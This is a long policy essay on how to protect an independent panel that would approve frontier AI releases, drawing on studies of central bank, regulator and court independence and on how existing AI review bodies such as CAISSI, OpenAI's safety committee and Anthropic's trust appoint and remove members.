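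The June 2026 proposal would open companies' records, staff and systems to inspection, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer that refused inspection for a month could be fined about $30 million, which it might accept for an important launch. Withholding approval until the developer hands over the documents would be a stronger sanction. Every additional person with access to an unreleased model might leak its weights, so the panel would also need expensive security.

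A government can also narrow the panel's mandate, as the White House did with its own voluntary scheme when it exempted open models. A mandate can shrink even if nobody amends it. S. 2938 would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation. A threshold based on tested capabilities would last longer, but it would still need updating. If the panel updated it, developers would reasonably complain that the panel was deciding the extent of its own power.

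### Closing the panel

A legislature can also abolish the panel, as Hungary's parliament did with its data protection office. A panel created by ordinary statute would have no legal defense against this.

Some bills would make abolition even easier by setting an expiry date. The program in S. 2938 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the auditing rules in the June 2026 proposal would end after three. Opponents would then only have to block the renewal. Expiry would also cut short any longer terms, so a member appointed for nine years to a panel that expired after seven would serve at most seven.

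A statute could instead keep the ban on unapproved releases in force after the panel closes, until a successor starts work. Developers would then have a strong reason to want a working panel, because abolishing it would not let them release models without approval. But a legislature that carelessly failed to replace the panel could freeze open-weight publishing for years. Legislators could still repeal the ban along with the panel, but they would have to vote openly to let developers publish without review.

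## What studies of central banks, courts and regulators found

Governments and companies can get around most of the protections described so far, so it is unclear how much legal protection changes people's behavior. Most of the evidence comes from central banks, because nearly every country has one and publishes an inflation rate to judge it by. Governments often want lower interest rates and easier credit, especially before elections, but going too far with either pushes prices up. If the law helps central bankers resist this pressure, countries with better-protected governors should have less inflation.

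### Turning statutes into scores

The best-known index of central bank independence comes from *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992). It scores sixteen features of central bank laws from 0 to 1, with 1 the most independent, and covers up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. Limits on lending to the government get half the total weight, and the bank's stated objectives and its control over policy get 15 per cent each. The remaining 20 per cent is split equally among four items about the governor, who heads the bank.

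On term length, a law scores 1 if the governor serves more than eight years, 0.25 if the term is four years, and 0 if it is shorter than four years or lasts as long as the appointer likes. On appointment, a law scores 1 if the bank's own board chooses the governor, 0.5 if the legislature does, and 0 if one or two members of the executive do. On dismissal, a law scores 0.83 if it allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if the executive can dismiss the governor unconditionally. The fourth item is whether the governor may hold another government post.

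| 1980s score | Argentina | United States | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of term | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Who appoints | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Dismissal | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Other government posts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of the four governor items | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Whole index | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Changes of governor per year, 1950–89 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Argentina scored 0.58 on the governor items, which have a weight of 0.20, so they contribute about 0.12 to its total of 0.40. Argentina's law scored higher on those items than the American one, mainly because it allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy. Yet Argentine governors lasted about thirteen months on average. They all followed a tradition of offering to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed, so no government needed to test the dismissal clause.

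The scoring of dismissal is also questionable. A law that does not mention dismissal gets the top score of 1, but under American law silence usually means that the president can dismiss an official at will. In the 1980s France scored 1 for dismissal and 0 for length of term, so the two items gave opposite ratings of its governor's job security.

Each governor item also counts for only 5 per cent of the index. A country that replaced removal at will with a strict for-cause rule would raise its total by about 0.04. Studies that use the whole index therefore mostly measure things other than tenure and removal.

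### Counting how often governors change

Because of cases like Argentina, Cukierman and colleagues also measured independence in practice by the turnover rate, which is the average number of changes of governor per year. A rate of 0.25 means governors last four years on average. The researchers suspected that independence suffers seriously above a threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25, because governors then change at least as often as governments do. No industrial country averaged above 0.2 over the four decades, but more than half of the developing countries did.

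Longer legal terms for central bank governors were only weakly associated with lower turnover. The legal term and the decade together accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in turnover. In most countries, governors left before their legal terms ended.

Turnover, like a count of dismissals, is a flawed measure of independence, because a governor who always does what the government wants may keep his job for decades. Iceland changed its governor once in 29 years, the lowest rate in the sample, but its inflation averaged 32 per cent in the 1980s. High turnover can mislead too, because governors also leave for better jobs.

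Cukierman and colleagues asked monetary specialists how central banks in 23 countries worked in practice, for example whether the bank ever won a conflict with the government. The answers predicted inflation in the 1980s well. However, the specialists presumably knew their countries' inflation rates, and they may have judged a bank to be independent partly because prices were stable.

### Does legal protection lower inflation?

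The findings on inflation differ sharply between rich and poor countries. To keep a few extreme inflation rates from dominating the results, Cukierman and colleagues replaced the inflation rate π with π/(1 + π), which is 0.5 when prices double in a year. They compared countries decade by decade.

In industrial countries, inflation was lower where the law gave central banks more independence. The gap between Belgium's legal independence score of 0.17 and West Germany's 0.69 corresponds to a difference of roughly three or four percentage points in annual inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no detectable difference, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often. An increase in turnover from one new governor every five years to one every two years would correspond to a rise in inflation from, say, 11 per cent to about 23 per cent.

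The result for industrial countries came from the part of the index that scores limits on lending to the government. The rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal added nothing significant, so this research does not prove that for-cause protection lowers inflation. Those rules may still matter, since the scoring was crude and governors in rich countries rarely lost their jobs early, regardless of the law.

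Even the overall link has not held up well. Early studies of a few industrial countries found it, but later studies of more countries had mixed results, according to VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency*. Its own estimates, using the 1992 data and a newer measure, showed a "puzzlingly weak or non-existent" relationship.

The main difficulty with these studies is that countries that respect independence may also be the ones that legislate it. Suppose voters in a country hate inflation. They elect politicians who write a strong central bank law, and they would also punish a minister who bullied the governor. Inflation stays low, but it might have stayed as low without the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists this among the critics' main objections, noting that a desire for stability may produce independent central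 banks.

High inflation can also cause turnover, because governments may fire central bank governors who let prices rise. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation predicted higher turnover. To isolate turnover's effect on inflation, they used turnover predicted from earlier data, including the previous decade's inflation, and still found an effect. But this method works only if past inflation affects present inflation solely through turnover. That is hard to accept, because they also estimated that inflation was very persistent.

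Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?*, used data on 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that governors were more likely to lose their jobs in years when inflation was high. Once they allowed for this, governor turnover no longer significantly predicted differences in inflation between countries, and they concluded that turnover is a poor indicator of independence.

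A later paper by the same economists, *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2010), is more useful for designing a panel. It examined governors who left before their legal terms ended. Early departure was more likely with elections and political instability, which is when a legal term is supposed to protect governors. It was also more likely when private credit was larger relative to the economy and as more of the legal term passed.

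### Regulators in Western Europe

Researchers can compare regulators more closely, because one country may have several of them under different rules. Hanretty and Koop (2012) studied 87 agencies in seventeen Western European countries, in fields such as energy, medicines and financial markets, for *Shall the law set them free?* They scored each agency's formal independence from provisions like the length of its head's term, the grounds for dismissal and whether the head could serve again. They left out the method of appointment because it did not fit with the other provisions, so their results can't show whether it matters who appoints the head.

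To measure actual independence, they collected the dates of service of 321 chief executives and combined turnover with political vulnerability, the share of changes of government that were followed by a change of chief executive within six months. An average agency scores 1. An agency whose heads last four years on average and lose their jobs after one in four changes of government scores about 0.2.

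The vulnerability measure picks up cases like that of Greece's financial markets regulator, where a new government replaced the whole board after the March 2004 election. But Hanretty and Koop found that dismissals were rare, and that governments wanting a new direction much more often declined to reappoint the head. Portugal did this to Abel Mateus, the chairman of its competition authority, after he quarreled with ministers over his tough measures against former state-owned utilities. This fits the earlier evidence that refusing to renew a term can work as a delayed dismissal.

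The study adjusted for how firmly each country upholds the rule of law and how many political actors must agree before a government can act. After these adjustments, an increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by about 0.2, roughly a quarter of the typical variation between agencies. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect.

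Without the adjustments, formal and actual independence had a correlation of only 0.03, which suggests that countries often wrote stronger protections where other conditions for independence were worse. A country may legislate independence because its politicians respect it or because they don't, so a simple comparison can be biased in either direction and could make effective laws look useless.

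The adjusted result also depends on the time window used. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of formal independence fell just short of statistical significance, even by a lenient standard. This evidence makes a modest benefit from better rules plausible but far from certain.

Their measures also don't reliably detect obedience. They argued that long-serving heads in their sample were not subservient, partly because most worked at agencies where no head had lost the job over a change of government. Some of the biographies support this. Valfrid Paulsson, who led Sweden's environmental regulator, successfully opposed his own government's plan to dam a river. But a head who survived every change of government by adapting to each new minister would also score as highly independent.

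### Courts and the need for several protections

Judges resemble release reviewers more than central bankers do, because judges decide separate cases and give reasons. Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, tested which legal protections are associated with courts that are independent in practice. They found that only the rules on selecting and removing judges made a difference, and that these worked in combination.

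Careful selection and secure tenure are likely to reinforce each other, because secure tenure also protects badly chosen judges, and careful selection achieves little if the government can dismiss the judges it produces. For a release panel, a shortlist from scientific bodies and a tribunal for removals could therefore achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects.

The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where other institutions could check the executive. The result for authoritarian regimes is surprising, since one might expect autocrats to ignore the rules. Perhaps written rules add less in democracies because judges there already have other protection, such as a free press.

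Other studies of courts are less favorable. *Constitutional rigidity and judicial independence* summarizes several that found a weak positive link between legal and actual independence, and others that found a weak negative one. It also cites work in which economic growth was associated with actual judicial independence but not with legal independence. Staton (2009) examined thirteen measures of judicial independence and found strong evidence that the legal and practical ones measure different things, so a country's score on one is a poor substitute for its score on the other.

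These disagreements make it risky to rely on Melton and Ginsburg's result alone, especially as constitutions and respect for courts may share causes. But their point about combinations could help explain the disagreements. If a removal rule works only alongside a good selection rule, a study that tests each rule separately, or adds them into one score, may miss the effect.

### Whether party limits change who serves

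Research on American commissions looks at members' views rather than their time in office. Dozens of federal agencies have limits like the FTC's on how many members can belong to one party. A president can in theory evade these limits by appointing sympathetic members of the other party. Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, asked whether the limits still affect the range of views on these agencies.

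Feinstein and Hemel found that rules limiting how many members can come from one party have come to matter more. Their explanation is that party and ideology have become more closely linked, so members from outside the president's party are now more likely to share their own party's views than the president's. They describe their results as consistent with this explanation, but the results don't prove it, because much else in American politics changed as the parties moved apart.

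The effect of party limits depends on how closely people's opinions follow their party. On open weights they don't follow it closely, since people in both parties disagree about whether publication spreads power or danger. A president could easily find someone from the other party who agreed with him about releases, so party limits on a release panel would probably work about as badly as critics once feared they would elsewhere.

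### Following one institution through time

Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by comparing the same institution before and after its rules or leaders change. Stiansen did this for the European Court of Human Rights and found less favoritism after the court moved to single terms.

*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, published by the International Monetary Fund, compares what happened after politically motivated changes of central bank governor with what happened elsewhere over the same period. This accounts for any lasting differences between the countries. After a change was announced, short-term interest rates fell, and both inflation and expected inflation rose. The effects were larger when the new governor held unorthodox views on monetary policy.

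Economic growth also rose for a time, which helps explain why governments are tempted to interfere. This design cannot rule out that governments replaced governors just as the economy was changing for other reasons. The results also depend on the researchers' judgement about which changes were political. Still, the study provides better evidence than a ranking of countries by their statutes.

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of pressure on officials who keep their jobs. Drechsel searched American presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had 6. The number of contacts alone does not measure pressure, because a president may call the central bank for advice during a recession.

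Drechsel therefore built the analysis around late 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election and met the Federal Reserve's chair, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of two successive quarters. Drechsel used a statistical model of contacts, interest rates, prices and other economic data. He defined political pressure as an event that raised contacts and prices while lowering interest rates, and assumed that such an event was the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971. He could then estimate how much similar pressure had mattered at other times.

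By these estimates, half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7 per cent over the following decade. Unlike the study of governor changes, Drechsel's found little sign of a gain in output or employment. The model assumes that pressure raises prices at first, so its findings on prices are the size of the effect and how long it lasts. The United States also suspended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, which could have caused inflation by itself. Drechsel tested for a general inflationary event in that year without using the data on contacts, and found only a short-lived rise in prices. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the central bank in the 1960s as another case gave similar results.

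Federal Reserve Board members already had fourteen-year terms when Nixon pressed Burns, so long terms did not keep political pressure from affecting policy. They may still have limited its effect, because Nixon might have gotten more of what he wanted, or gotten it sooner, from a board he could replace. Burns was also Nixon's friend, and tenure rules cannot stop a member from wanting to help a friend.

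Studies that follow one institution give fairly good evidence that hope of another term, direct pressure and political replacement all change decisions. There is much weaker evidence that a stronger removal clause alone prevents this. Such a clause seems to help most where selection rules are also sound and somebody outside the government will enforce it.

### From interest rates to model releases

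These findings are less certain for a release panel, because most of the central bank and regulator studies score one person, the governor or chief executive. If a five-member panel were split three to two, replacing an ordinary member could reverse the outcome, and data on the chair's turnover would not show the change.

Central banks also set interest rates many times a year and can correct a mistake at the next meeting. Researchers can look for the effects of pressure in decades of price data. A release panel would make few rulings, and a single wrong approval could cause most of the harm the panel ever causes.

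So few rulings would also make pressure very hard to detect. Suppose a panel approves 50 per cent of applications when its members feel secure and 65 per cent when they fear losing their seats. A researcher would need about 170 rulings made under each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A panel that ruled on twenty models a year would need seventeen years to produce them, even if its members felt threatened for exactly half that time. The models would also change over those years, so a rise in approvals might only mean that developers had improved their safeguards.

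The few engineers who can test frontier models can easily find other work, so turnover above 0.25 would be a much weaker sign of political pressure than it is for central bank governors. Checking whether members leave soon after rulings would help only partly, because some departures will follow rulings by chance. If each member of a nine-member panel has a 10 per cent chance of leaving early in any year, about 38 per cent of rulings will be followed by an early departure within six months. An investigator would also need to know why members left and who hired them.

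The largest gap in these studies is independence from companies. Hanretty and Koop deliberately measured independence from politicians only, and they mention an earlier argument that an agency may be freer from politicians because it depends more on the firms it regulates. Drechsel could count Nixon's meetings because archivists kept the president's schedule, but developers have no comparable duty to record their executives' calls to reviewers. Suppose Brandt, the virologist from the earlier examples, softens a ruling because she hopes to work for the developer, then serves out her nine years and takes the job. Any of the turnover measures would still count her long tenure as evidence of independence.

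## Who appoints and dismisses AI reviewers today

None of the best-known AI review bodies can forbid an outside developer from publishing a model's weights, but several do part of a release panel's job. Government institutes test models, international panels of scientists advise on risks, and a committee at OpenAI can hold back that company's own releases. Anthropic's trust often comes up in the same discussions, but it chooses company directors and does not review models. The important facts about each body are who appoints its members, how long they serve, who can remove them, who funds it, and who decides what is made public.

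### Four days at the American center

The US government's main AI testing office is a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements by May 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs from 2024.

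In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. He was out of the job after four days, and there are two accounts of why.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account. Burns was still completing the paperwork to join when the department chose Chris Fall instead. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. But according to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

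The two accounts differ on whether Burns had actually started the job and on why he lost it. In both, the administration dropped its own choice within days, and there is no mention of any failing on his part. His time at Anthropic was well known, so the most likely explanation is that one office chose him and a more powerful one objected.

Burns also had an obvious conflict of interest, because he had recently worked at Anthropic and the center tests models from Anthropic and its competitors. A rule on recusal and share sales could have dealt with that before anyone offered him the job. If the Post's sources are right, he lost the job because of Anthropic's quarrel with the government, and future candidates from the company would have reason to expect similar treatment.

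Fall resigned in July, after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, had simply called him "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Both statements could be true, but an unwritten term known only to his superiors gives a director no more security than having no term.

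Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director as well. The Senate had confirmed him in May 2026, according to ANSI (2026), the American standards association. The center's leader has therefore been through a public hearing, though senators were considering him for the NIST job. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there still wasn't one in early November.

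The director's legal position is weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that Congress has not written the center's responsibilities into a statute. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds AI safety work.) A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would do so. The draft published by the House Science Committee (2026) includes a clause on the director and a study of whether the center should move elsewhere in the Commerce Department or become its own agency. A statute would make the center harder to abolish quietly, but it would do less to protect the director because the Supreme Court allows few limits on dismissing federal officials.

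### What the center may publish

Reviewers can lose control over who sees their evidence even if no one can overrule them on it. In June 2026 administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its reports on AI models while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the instruction to growing fear that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

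That fear is a good reason to keep some test details secret, since attackers could follow a detailed account of how a model helped a tester break into a network, but it is a weak reason to withhold the conclusion that the model can do it. The order had also created a rival to the center by telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified testing process. It let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that the center's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

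The center did later publish an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released a week after the Journal's story. In July, it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In November, the center asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. The Associated Press was therefore exaggerating when it wrote, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), that the center had stopped publishing its research.

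Still, both of those model assessments concerned Chinese products, which an American administration risks little by criticizing, and even the reporting on Chinese models seems incomplete. In August Representative Ro Khanna complained, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), that the center no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan called for it to study them. Khanna is a Democrat and has reason to embarrass the Commerce Department. His letter also asked why officials had blocked reports and taken down documents about the testing agreements.

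The Associated Press, citing two former officials who would not give their names, also reported that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people thought this might bring the center more attention and money, while critics feared that officials would tone down its findings to please the industry. Such an informal arrangement is hard to challenge because there may be no order to show a court.

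The government can ignore reviewers as well as silence them. The center had apparently tested at least one of two Anthropic models before the government's export order took them offline in June, but according to Transformer, its results had little influence on the decision. The people who did influence it included the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. The new classified process does not look better protected. According to the Brennan Center, CISA had lost a third of its staff and had been without a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it. Outsiders therefore cannot check who reviews what.

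### Who writes the test

Congress gives the center $10 million a year. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. Because its budget is so small, the center relies on companies for some of its tools.

In October, Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, published 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the center. The questions measure how much a model would help a novice with procedures that have both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject, and Scale had experts write the questions and tested about thirty models on them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said analyzing the results and making the policy decisions was the government's job.

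Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025 and publishes the weights of some of its models, so it has an interest in which answers count as dangerous. Nothing suggests that Meta influenced the questions, and a held-out test from a specialist firm is probably better than anything the center could have built alone. But a release panel that used outside tests would need to apply its conflict rules to the people who wrote them as well as to its own members.

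### Britain's institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is the American center's closest equivalent, and it has more than three times as many staff. Transformer put the institute's funding at almost six times the center's, and the Associated Press put it at about eight times. The multiples differ because Transformer seems to have counted the loan in the center's funding and the Associated Press did not, but both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

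The difference in funding shows in the two bodies' work. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list weaknesses that the British institute found, and neither lists any from the American center. But developers write these reports, so they have considerable control over how the public learns of the institute's findings.

The institute is formally hardly more independent than CAISSI. It is part of a government department and has no power to regulate. Its staff are officials rather than panel members with fixed terms, and no statute prevents a minister from reorganising it. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 a former head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's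 signals intelligence agency, became its interim director.

These close ties give the institute influence that the American center lacks. They also mean that a model tester may have to advise a prime minister who has already promised to welcome a developer. The institute has been more stable than CAISI so far, but that seems to be due more to British ministers' restraint than to any rule.

### The European and United Nations panels

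The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel that looks more like a release panel than either institute does. Its members are outside experts who, under the act, must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone. Under an implementing regulation of March 2025, the European Commission selects up to sixty members for two-year terms, which it can renew.

The panel advises the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, when it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The Commission decides both whether to act on an alert and whether to renew each panel member's term. A Commission that serves its full five years will decide on every seat at least twice.

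This arrangement may suit a panel that mainly helps the Commission. Dropping one inconvenient expert out of sixty would also change little, unless it made the others more cautious. But the arrangement would be a bad model for a panel that had to rule against the body that appoints it.

An alert would also come too late for a model released with open weights, because the act does not require developers to get the panel's approval before release. The Commission could eventually order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the order would work only for a model kept on the company's own servers.

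The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, but it summarizes research and does not judge individual models. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 with forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The secretary-general held an open call and proposed forty names for the forty seats, so governments could accept or reject his list but had no alternative candidates to choose from. The assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

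No single government can dismiss a member of the UN's AI panel, and the United States could not block the list of members by voting against it. The WTO's appeals court would have survived under the same voting rule. But the panel's terms all began together, so all forty seats will come up at the same time, and the next secretary-general will have a large say in who fills them. The panel's independence is also easier to tolerate because its reports cannot block anyone's actions.

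### A committee that can halt a release

Of these bodies, only OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a clear power to stop a model's release. OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left it that September, and it became a group of directors led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have challenged the change in court, allowed it in return for written commitments. Under these commitments, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require OpenAI to hold back a model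 even when the company's other rules would allow its release. Kolter is a member of the nonprofit's board but not of the business's board, though he may attend its meetings.

Meta's trust has no close equivalent to the two attorneys general, who are elected officials OpenAI did not choose and who could take the company to court if it ignored its promises. However, they have little time and no laboratory for testing models. They would probably notice if OpenAI abolished the committee, but they might never learn that it had reviewed a model too leniently.

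The members have weak protection. They are directors of the organisation whose products they review, and the board that puts a director on a committee can normally remove her from it. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the business when the undertakings took effect. The nonprofit also owned about a quarter of the business, so it stood to gain a lot of money from successful releases. A member who wanted to stop an important launch would be opposing her fellow directors and reducing the value of the nonprofit's main asset.

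OpenAI has published open weights, most notably for two models in August 2025, so the committee's power covers decisions that nobody can reverse. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or asked for changes, because its proceedings were confidential. A company has good reasons to keep discussions of unreleased products private, but this confidentiality prevents outsiders from judging whether the committee has been too lenient.

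### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one step further from release decisions, because its trustees pick the directors, who supervise the managers who decide what to release. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), which American companies must submit before they sell shares to the public. It describes a special class of shares, Class T, that lets the trust elect and remove directors who will together make up a majority of the board's authorized seats. The shares pay no dividends, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

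The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and vote on their successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post. Anthropic's managers therefore cannot name a replacement themselves, whereas Meta appoints the trustees behind its Oversight Board. But the trust's founding design, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), requires the trustees to consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. It also lets the company and large long-term shareholders enforce the trust, and neither would obviously defend a trustee who wanted to slow a profitable launch.

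Trustees serve terms of only one year, and one who annoys her colleagues can lose her seat at their next vote. The trust has had a fair amount of turnover. Anthropic announced that two of the founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, were leaving as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, was the newest trustee in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that Anthropic pushed anyone out.

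The trust has a board majority only if it fills its seats. In early October, the trust could choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the tie-breaking vote, so the shareholders' directors could have won if each group had voted together. The filing entitles the trust to a majority of *authorized* seats, which gives it much less control if the trustees are slow to appoint directors.

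Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees together can also override the trust. A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. That seems right, but it is not a serious criticism, because the trust's stated job is to choose people who will balance profit against the company's public purpose.

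That distance matters for a release decision. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But to block a release, trustees without their own test results would have to hear about a dangerous model in time, disagree with the managers' view of it, and persuade or replace directors before the launch. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A late intervention could still do some good at Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, but not at a company that had published them.

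### Google's nine-day council

A panel with no protection is easy to end, as Google's was in 2019. On 26 March that year, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of its technology, including AI. The council was to meet four times that year. Google had chosen every member, and the council could not block a product.

Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to another member, the head of a drone company. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council. Google closed it on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

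The pressure came from staff and the public, who objected to the council's membership and were not trying to change a ruling. Many critics had a serious point about the selection, since Google had consulted few of the people its products affect. But a company that can dissolve a panel in an afternoon to end an embarrassing news story could do the same when the panel threatens a launch. A slower and more open selection might have prevented the dispute, and a fixed term would at least have forced Google to work through it with the members.

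### A private regulator paid for by developers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent industry body to set standards for the most advanced AI, according to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

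FINRA's rules on appointment are more careful than those of any AI body described so far. Brokerage firms elect some of its governors, with seats reserved for small and large firms, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it. Governors serve three-year terms. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and can remove a governor for willful violations or abuse of authority, but only after notice and a hearing. The firms fund FINRA through fees, which they cannot avoid by leaving because nearly every broker that deals with the public has to belong.

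This would be harder to do for AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can deprive it of funds or dominate its elections. If six developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply about 17 per cent of the budget and would expect to be heard. Companies that sell closed models might also hold most of the industry's votes on rules for their open-weight competitors. Membership would have to be compulsory, because a developer that expected a refusal could otherwise stay out. And since federal law generally requires a government agency to have final authority over a private regulator, that agency's officials would need protection too.

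### Licensed auditors and embedded evaluators

Some proposals would use several competing reviewers instead of one panel. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have CAISSI license private organisations to audit developers' models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but, according to Transformer, would not have to follow its recommendations. If developers could also choose their auditor, a strict one would soon lose customers, which would put pressure on it to be lenient even without threats from a minister.

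The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies or by contractors they have selected, and proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. An evaluator's next contract would then depend on pleasing the clearinghouse rather than the last developer, so the clearinghouse's leaders would need the same fixed terms and removal rules as a release panel. Evelyn Aswad, a law professor who has served on Meta's Oversight Board, took up the same subject a month later in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations: Some Inconvenient Questions*, written for the website Just Security.

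A third approach puts reviewers inside the laboratory. California has a plan for embedded verifiers, and Amodei backed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlines possible federal legislation. Amodei also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry.

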